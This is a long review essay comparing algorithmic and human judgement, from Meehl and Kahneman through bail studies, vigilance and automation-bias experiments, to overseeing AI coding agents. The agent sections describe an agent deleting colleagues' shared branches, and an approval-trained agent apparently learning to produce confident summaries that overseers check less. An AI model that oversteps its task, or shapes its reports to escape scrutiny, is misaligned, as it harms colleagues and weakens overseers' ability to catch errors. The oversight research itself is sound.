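At a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in September 2017, Kahneman called the finding about clinicians and their models "fundamental" and said that most human errors are better viewed as random noise than as bias. He concluded that "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible", because even a mediocre algorithm gains so much from being consistent. Where replacement is impossible, he said, people should follow a disciplined procedure that makes them behave more like an algorithm. His remarks appear in Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*.

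He saw no reason to limit programs to prediction and reserve evaluation, the judgement of how good an outcome is, for people. He argued that a program that observed someone's choices could make better choices for that person, because it would be free of noise. He expected robots to read emotions better than people do, and thought many old people would rather be looked after by a friendly robot than by their children. He also thought a robot that had learned enough would be wiser than a person, because it would take a broader view. He considered it premature to set limits on a young field that was moving faster than anyone had expected.

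Kahneman was right to be wary of setting limits, given the progress since. His claim about evaluation is harder to defend. *Noise* itself warns, in a passage that Hai-Jew (2023) quotes in *Book review*, that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, because they may have no true value to measure error against. Someone who orders fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday has not necessarily made a mistake, and a program that perfectly repeated their usual choices could also repeat the ones they regret.

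The book also makes a more modest claim about prediction. Hai-Jew quotes it as saying that models are "consistently better than people, but not much better", since so much about the future is unknowable. Much of its advice is about making human judgement less noisy, for instance through a "noise audit", in which several people judge the same cases and the organisation measures how far they disagree.

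### Judges deciding bail

*Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), the text of a lecture by Sunstein on the Blog of the APA, describes a newer comparison between machine learning and judges. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm to predict which defendants would flee or commit crimes if released before trial, using the same data judges have at the hearing. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

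The judges did worst with the most dangerous defendants, releasing 48.5% of those the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to return to court and 62.7% were rearrested. Bias as well as noise caused much of the judges' error. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people accused of minor offences and too harsh with low-risk people accused of serious ones. Further research found that judges were also more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed in their mugshots.

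The estimated savings come from past records, which can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. The figures for released defendants don't have this problem, and they cast doubt on the idea that experienced judges can reliably recognise dangerous defendants.

### Can machine learning turn noise into bias?

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticises *Noise* for treating AI like an old-fashioned formula. Programmers write the rules in traditional software, but a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. If those examples are noisy human decisions, the model may learn their quirks. Training can also involve chance, so the same data can produce different models.

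Consistent decisions may still be bad. If developers train a sentencing model only on the harshest judges' decisions, the variation between judges becomes a bias towards harsh sentences that affects every defendant. The review also objects that such models often predict what people have done when the question is what they should do. Its example is a risk tool that classed Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. The tool predicted who would be arrested, not who would commit a crime.

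The review concludes that *Noise* is wrong to treat bias and noise as independent. The equation still holds, because it is true by arithmetic, but the case for switching to a model may not. If the insurer's new software cuts noise from 4 to 0 but raises bias from 3 to 6, total error rises from 25 to 36.

Defenders of algorithms reply that human decisions are also flawed. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that public officials should ask whether the human or the digital process works better, not whether the digital one is perfect. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, concedes that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, but stresses that people are also biased and inconsistent. Comparing the two processes is the right standard, and neither a model's occasional errors nor the fact that formulas beat psychiatrists decades ago is enough to settle that comparison.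 Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case, after checking that machine learning suits the task and improves on the existing process.

### From formulas to AI agents

An AI agent has a different kind of task from Goldberg's equations. The psychologists answered one question 861 times, using the same 11 scores for each patient, and their answers could be checked against the hospitals' diagnoses. The coding agent that a programmer asked to "clean up old branches" had no such list of scores and had to work out for itself what mattered, which is the part of the work that Dawes thought people were good at. The older studies therefore provide little evidence about whether the programmer or the agent would do it better.

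Sunstein's lecture in the Blog of the APA lists local knowledge among the things that some people may have and an algorithm may lack. For example, a programmer may know that a colleague is coming back from holiday tomorrow to finish work on one of those branches. Even strong supporters of formulas accept some exceptions of this kind. The dispute is over how often people are right when they think they have found one.

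The narrower decision about whether to allow a single command is much closer to the cases Meehl studied. It comes up thousands of times, the answer is yes or no, and a company can often find out afterwards which commands did harm. The company can then give the same commands to people and to an automatic check, and compare their hit rates and false alarm rates. If the check does better on both, the argument for letting people overrule it on routine commands is weak.

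Kahneman's main argument for algorithms was that they give the same answer to the same problem, but agents built on language models often don't. These models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may delete the shared branches on one run and ask a question first on the next. We would have to measure this noise in both agents and programmers to know which is less noisy. Running an agent several times and comparing the answers would help, much as averaging helped Goldberg's psychologists, but it would not remove an error that the agent makes on every run.

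Errors of that kind matter more when many organisations use the same model. The equation gives the average error per decision, but not how the errors are distributed among people. If a careless loan officer turns down an applicant because of a gap for parental leave, the applicant can try another bank. But if every bank uses the same model and it makes this mistake, the applicant may not get a loan anywhere, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall than the loan officers did.

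A shared error is at least easier to find, and correcting the model corrects it everywhere. The *Michigan Law Review* piece suggests that such an error may also be easier to challenge in court. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion could not sue as a group, partly because they couldn't show that thousands of managers had used their discretion in the same way. If one model had made all those decisions, there would have been only one decision process to examine.

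## The case that people make poor monitors of machines

Kahneman wanted the machine to make the final decision, with a person as a fail-safe who would rarely need to act. Many of the psychologists and engineers who study pilots, radar operators and power-plant crews think this is the job people do worst. People who wait for a reliable machine to fail become less attentive and lose the practice they need to step in. These researchers conclude that a human check shouldn't count as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works.

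This claim is about the job more than the person's judgement. Even an excellent radiologist may stop double-checking a machine after it has given hundreds of correct results.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to do well, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

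Mackworth sat people in front of a clock whose hand moved in small, regular steps. About 12 times every half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, the hand jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a button. A session usually lasted two hours. Mackworth reported in 1948 that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same "vigilance decrement", in which people detect fewer rare signals as a session goes on. At least half of the loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes. Separately, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

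*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what goes wrong. The watchers might become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or they might want more evidence before pressing the button. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger than the rest. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, but participants' ability to tell the two kinds of row apart did not, which suggests that they had become more cautious. The review raises another possibility, that people stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming presses nothing,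 so hits and false alarms fall together in that case too. A clearer display might help someone who can't see the difference, but it would do less for someone who is daydreaming.

Mackworth's 10% is a poor estimate for other kinds of work, because few jobs are as monotonous as watching that clock. The National Academies describe experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals in which performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout. In another experiment, people who had practised until detection became automatic showed no decline. A programmer reading an agent's commands has more varied material than Mackworth's participants had, so their performance may decline less. But agents issue commands quickly, and detection gets worse when harmless events arrive faster, even if the share of events that matter stays the same.

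### Losing the practice

A person who notices a failure must also know what to do about it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, wrote about this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the central irony: as an automated system becomes more capable, its operators lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, so they are least prepared when they are most needed.

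An operator at a chemical plant who adjusts the valves by hand every day learns how the plant responds. After the company installs an automatic controller, the operator mostly watches. When the controller fails, it is probably because something unusual has happened, and the operator has to take over a plant that is already running abnormally, with skills they haven't used for months.

Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant still have skills from the days of manual control, which their successors will never have learned. Early success with human monitors may therefore not last. Even a well-practised monitor can't check each decision by working it out again if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and from more information than a person can. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

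Researchers have begun to measure how quickly people who work with AI lose skills in this way.

### When the aid is wrong

The decline in vigilance happens even when people watch without help. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues asked whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have caught. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999.

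Eighty students each used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

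Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

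On average, the participants underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated these results as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. The overall scores are less alarming. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer right on the other 12. Each failure therefore lost about as many correct responses as four correct prompts gained. With the same reliance on it, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about one event in five.

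This calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a real cockpit one missed engine fire could matter more than any number of prompt button presses. Still, people sometimes conclude more from the experiment than it supports. The aid made the students much worse at catching its errors but better at the job as a whole.

### Where attention goes

A student who follows a wrong instruction may have seen the gauge but believed the computer, or may never have looked at it. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a plane. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

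The students showed no general preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01, and students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came from failing to check. But reading a story with the percentages written out is very different from working in a busy cockpit, and the study can't rule out a bias that appears only under pressure.

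In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine that usually works, and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Attention can also lapse so that a person looks at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

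They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not cure complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

Another of Skitka's experiments refines the findings on training and teams. It used the same simulator with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made a difference to either kind of error. But students taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The lesson did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce. This gives some support to the AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but only for errors of commission.

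The pairs were a weak form of double-checking. They shared a screen, one partner pressed all the buttons, and the other had 75 multiplication problems to do. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately. Their checks would be more independent than the pairs' were, so the failure of the pairs does not show that the rule will fail.

In a 1998 study of professional pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that experimentally making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so overseers' own reports of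 whether they checked are unreliable.

### Patriot and Aegis

Employers can influence these habits through training and procedures. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire without human input in their most automatic setting. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the two services have used them in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

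Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile-defence system, because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics later said the training taught rote drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the Gulf War of 1991. In the Iraq war of 2003, it played a part in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified allied aircraft, and three people died in total. In some of these incidents, Patriot was not in fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong identification. The crew could have stopped the launch, but their training and experience had taught them to react fast and trust the system.

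The Navy gave its sailors a bigger role. Several qualified people on an Aegis ship help identify a radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning.

This did not protect the Navy from error. In 1988, while fighting Iranian ships, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

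The Patriot crews accepted a machine's mistake, while the *Vincennes* crew failed to take in a machine's correct answer. The two services' habits probably made different errors more likely, but a few incidents can't establish this, especially when the systems had different missions. The manual also appeared three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Nobody can calculate hit rates or false alarm rates from these cases either, because Kahn and colleagues do not count the times crews decided correctly.

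### Proof before adoption

If oversight depends so much on the setting, a law that merely requires a person to be present may achieve little. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested to Green that people mostly can't do what these policies require.

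Green also argues that such policies can lead people to accept a flawed system. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy a fraud score, and critics doubt its accuracy. The agency promises that an official will review every score, and the critics lose their best argument. But the score is no more accurate, and the official rarely changes it. When the agency wrongly accuses someone, the vendor can point out that an official made the final decision, and the agency can blame that official for missing the mistake.

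Green instead proposes a two-stage process of "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they were approved. For the fraud score, the agency might test its officials on old cases with known outcomes and publish the results.

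The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the system and can afford the test. It goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design systems for effective oversight but doesn't explicitly require testing the people who will do it. Lawmakers have mostly not taken this approach. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, in the White House's framework and in state bills.

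By Coglianese and Lai's standard, the agency should also test its current procedure on the same cases, since a new method that makes mistakes may still be better than the current one. Even with that comparison, Green and Kahneman would draw different conclusions if the officials failed their test. Kahneman would be inclined to let the algorithm decide alone if it made fewer errors. Green would say that the agency had lost one of its reasons for thinking the system safe to adopt, and that it had to make the case for the system again without that reason.

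### Overseers of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply this research to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Pilots and plant operators monitor as trained specialists, whereas someone using an agent usually has to supervise it while trying to get something else done. The agent produces plans, commands, reasoning and reports faster than anyone can read them. It also requests approval so often that people stop paying close attention. Most testers in the trial that Anthropic commissioned let the dangerous command through.

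People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use such agents, describes such heuristics as ways to handle trade-offs and get around the difficulties of review. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, as was the students' reliance on the flight aid, and they fail in the same circumstances.

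The most original part of the argument is that training may lead people to check AI systems even less. Developers often use people's approval as a signal of success when they train or evaluate an AI system. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a detailed one that raises doubts. An agent trained on those approvals may learn to produce more of the confident summaries, which people check less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not demonstrated it in a working product. It could arise without any intention to deceive, because what people approve can differ from what they would approve after careful thought.

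They propose that developers and employers share the work of supporting overseers. A developer could let a coding agent finish a self-contained piece of work and show all the changes together, instead of interrupting the overseer at every command. Automatic checks could handle whatever needs no judgement. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve.

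Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers a break or more training if they miss several. Another warning sign is when a reviewer spends less and less time on each decision while approving the same share. Mitchell and colleagues admit that these checks are workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees, and that people may learn to do well on them without reviewing any better.

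Several of these ideas have a basis in older experiments. Breaks and feedback helped Mackworth's clock-watchers, and planted errors would provide the feedback that ordinary monitoring lacks. But no experiment has yet tested these ideas together on people supervising agents. The slogan also goes beyond the evidence, because much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to write or think, rather than people who oversee it. A reviewer who spends the day finding faults in an agent's code may be practising a skill that someone who only accepts the code is losing.

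Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too quickly for users to form stable habits. The first argument is stronger, because rapid change makes adaptation harder but could also remove some of the failures that people now have to catch.

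### Why aviation became safer

Commercial flying is the obvious counterexample to the claim that people monitor machines poorly. Computers do much of the routine work on an airliner and pilots remain responsible for the flight, yet Kahn and colleagues note that automation has made flying safer overall. If people were hopeless monitors, we might expect automation to have made it more dangerous.

Airbus and Boeing divide control between pilot and aircraft differently. Airbus sets hard limits that prevent pilots from making the aircraft do anything that would damage it or cause a loss of control. Boeing warns pilots but lets them proceed. Both approaches have good safety records, which Kahn and colleagues attribute to applying each one consistently in design, training and operations. Pilots are also highly trained, work under close supervision and usually stick to one type of aircraft.

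Plane crashes show what can happen when these conditions are not met. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help stabilise the aircraft. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained it to them properly, and they did not respond as the company had assumed they would. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and, amid many alerts, failed to recognise the stall. Some critics suspected that Airbus's protections had left pilots with too little practice flying in such conditions, much as Bainbridge had feared.

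Aviation's record shows that automation and human responsibility can be combined safely, but not how much of the safety comes from pilots catching the automation's mistakes. The students in Skitka's study also did better with an aid, while becoming far worse at noticing its failures. To measure the pilots' contribution, one would need to know how often the automation goes wrong in flight and how often crews correct it.

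Car drivers monitor automation without most of aviation's safeguards. Tesla's Autopilot steers but requires drivers to stay alert, and a software update can give them new features without training or a test. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the system and wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". American safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

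Someone supervising a coding agent is more like the Tesla driver than the airline pilot. New versions arrive every few months, usually with notes that the user may not read, and no one has to qualify before approving a command that deletes a colleague's work.

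## The case for skilled human judgement

The students in Skitka's flight simulator were beginners, and most Tesla drivers have never trained to supervise a car. Defenders of skilled judgement would rather consider people who have done a job for twenty years. They argue that these people notice things nobody thought to put into a model, and that an organisation loses this knowledge if it stops them from overruling a machine.

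### Recognising a fire

The psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how experts decide when they have no time to compare options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire commanders who had 23 years' experience on average. Each commander recounted a difficult incident, and the interviewers picked out the moments when the commander could have done something else. The commanders compared options at only 18 of these 156 moments. At 127 they recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do, usually within a minute.

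One officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at the back, which seemed to be the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot but oddly quiet. The officer had no idea what was wrong, but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer put the decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the officer noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

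Klein calls this process a recognition-primed decision. The expert recognises the kind of situation, and one plausible action comes to mind. The expert imagines carrying it out, then goes ahead if it seems likely to work. If not, the expert adjusts it or considers another.

The interviews show how commanders decide but not how often they are right, because Klein and colleagues did not grade the decisions. The researchers relied on memories of unusual incidents and often had to infer what the alternatives had been. Recognition also helped less in unfamiliar situations. When an oil pumping station burned for almost a week, officers compared options or had to invent them at 12 of 22 decision points, but at 17 of 134 in the other incidents.

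### Simple rules that suit their surroundings

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, defends mental shortcuts, or heuristics, for a different reason. Tversky and Kahneman studied heuristics mainly through the errors they cause, whereas Gigerenzer asks where each one works well. In a 1999 study, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called "take the best" on 20 sets of real data. Each task was to say which of two things scored higher, such as which of two schools had more dropouts. Someone using the rule starts with the most informative clue. If that clue separates the two schools, they choose on that clue alone. If not, they move on to the next one.

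The researchers compared take the best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. On the data used to set the weights, regression was right 77% of the time and take the best 75%. On new data, take the best was right 71% of the time, Dawes's equal weights 69% and regression 68%. Regression fell behind because it had partly fitted chance patterns in the first set.

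The study shows that ignoring information can be sensible, and that a doctor who decides on one or two signs isn't necessarily reasoning badly, as long as the signs are informative and considered in the right order. It does not show that people outperform models, because a computer applied the rule.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. In the resulting article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and that it needs two conditions. The environment must have what they call high validity, meaning that it contains stable cues to what is happening or about to happen. The person must also have practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

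Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some new to the medical literature, which were then used in a training programme. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it, so practice can't make a trader's hunches dependable.

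High validity does not require certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets pay off over time. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease.

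People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Professionals may also be skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may be expert with figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals.

Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about how far to trust intuition on unfamiliar problems. In an interview with McKinsey, Kahneman said he would be wary of experts' intuition except on problems they had dealt with many times. Klein was more willing to listen to it, but said that people should examine a gut feeling before acting on it.

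Kahneman and Klein's view of algorithms is closer to Meehl's than one might expect from Klein. They concluded that algorithms clearly do better than people in two opposite situations. In the first, the cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently. In the second, the environment is so regular that people fail only through lapses of attention, as with automatic trains at airports. They put loan approval in the first group, because few borrowers default and defaults are hard to predict. They thought replacing loan officers with algorithms had made lending fairer, faster and cheaper.

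Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs: the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that won't soon change. Because conditions do change, they say people must keep supervising the algorithm. They admit that this is hard to maintain, citing Skitka and Mosier's experiments as evidence that people become passive when an algorithm is in charge. They add that staff often resist algorithms, and that many algorithms work less well in practice than in theory. Kahneman tended to see these problems as obstacles to overcome, while Klein tended to see them as reasons to doubt formal methods.

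### Can people become skilled at supervising an agent?

Some of an AI agent's errors have stable signs. A command that deletes everything matching a pattern, or that affects a server other people use, is risky whichever agent wrote it, and an experienced programmer can learn to spot such commands at a glance. Other errors look like good work, because an agent that has misunderstood a request may describe what it did as fluently as one that understood it. An agent may also fail at a request it handled correctly the day before.

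Feedback is uneven too. When a program crashes, the programmer knows within seconds that something is wrong. But nobody may notice the loss of a shared branch until a colleague returns from holiday, and by then the programmer has approved hundreds of other commands. If an agent leaks a password and nobody traces the leak, the programmer never finds out. The programmer also learns little from refusing a command, because they don't see what it would have done. Since most commands are harmless, the programmer mostly learns from experience that approving is safe.

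Becoming skilled also takes time. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, although most skills take less. A programmer may have only a few months with one version of an agent before the next version stops making some errors and starts making others. The effects of a delete command on a server change much more slowly. On Kahneman and Klein's account, we should therefore expect fractionated expertise here as well. Programmers may become good at judging what an action will do but remain poor at sensing when an agent has misunderstood them.

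### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl, whose 1954 book began the case for formulas, also described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg on Thursday should ignore the formula.

A broken leg is easy to verify, almost decisive, and too rare for the formula to include. The programmer who knows that a colleague still needs a branch has a fact of this kind, as does the bank employee in Kahneman's fraud example.

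Meehl and his allies accepted the exception but warned that people claim it too often. A psychiatrist who finds a prisoner unusually sincere in an interview may treat this as a broken leg, although sincerity is hard to verify and may be a weak predictor of reoffending. Whether overrides help depends on how many of the claimed exceptions are real.

### When an override helps

Suppose a loan officer and a piece of software both judge the same 1,000 loan applications, each with a right answer of yes or no. The software is right 95% of the time and the officer 80%. Their errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely to be wrong on the applications the software gets wrong.

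| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (950) | 760 | 190 |
| Software wrong (50) | 40 | 10 |

The officer and the software disagree on 230 applications, and the software is right about 190 of them, or 83%. If the officer overrides the software every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

The assumption of independence makes little difference. Suppose the officer is right about all 50 of the software's errors. The officer's own 200 errors must then all be on applications that the software got right, so the software is still right in 200 of the 250 disagreements, or 80%. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the software is right in an even larger share. With these levels of accuracy, disagreement alone is never a good reason to override the software.

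An officer who is a weaker judge than the software overall can still improve accuracy by using information the software lacks. Suppose that the officer has decisive information of this kind in 20 of the 1,000 cases, and that the software gets all 20 wrong. If the officer overrides it only in those cases, accuracy rises from 95% to 97%.

But the officer may also see broken legs that aren't there. In the other 980 cases, the software makes only 30 errors. If the officer is still right 80% of the time, independently of the software, the two disagree on 214 of these cases, and the software is right in about 190 of them, or 89%. Each override based on an imagined exception therefore loses about 0.78 of a correct decision on average. The gain from the 20 real exceptions outweighs the loss from up to 25 imagined ones. With 40, accuracy falls to about 94%, and the bank would have done better to forbid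 overrides.

An officer who feels equally sure about both kinds will find it hard to stay within that limit. It would help to require a fact that someone else can check, such as a letter from an employer, before an override takes effect.

These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad. But stopping an agent may take a programmer one minute, while a wrong deletion sets a colleague back a week. With the numbers in the table, stopping at every disagreement prevents 40 errors and causes 190 needless stops, which is worthwhile if an error does more than about five times as much harm as a needless stop.

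### Overrides in hiring and bail

Field studies can show how often real overrides resemble broken-leg cases. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers hired with the test in place stayed about 25% longer, which mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within about three months.

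Managers often hired an applicant rated yellow or red over someone with a better rating. Managers who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter.

Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired at the same place a month or more later, so how long they stayed can be compared more directly with how long the people hired ahead of them stayed. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

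Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the managers were choosing productive workers even if they left early, but they had figures for output per hour for only about a quarter of the workers. A more serious weakness is that they couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which green applicants turned the job down. The pattern did hold in groups with enough green applicants to fill every job.

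These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues think managers' private information may be worth more in skilled jobs.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges went against it in 18% of cases. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

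Judges who release more people will usually see more of them reoffend, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it from the records of judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores, because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

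The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by tossing a coin. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the weaker ones, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

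Experience made little difference, as one would expect when judges never learn what a detained defendant would have done. The court also cannot simply give the best 10% of judges the final say, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify that group reliably.

Judges may also override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who follows one can perhaps point to it if the defendant reoffends.

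### Overrides in child protection

The best evidence for skilled overrides comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether staff followed the wrong scores.

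Staff mostly did not follow scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and to around 30% of the rest. The county then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra visits seem to have been justified.

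Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a report the tool had flagged as high-risk. They sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, and still sent 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

The staff may not have realised that a score was wrong. Most of the errors were small, and the staff had heard the call and could look up the family's correct records. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later will do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

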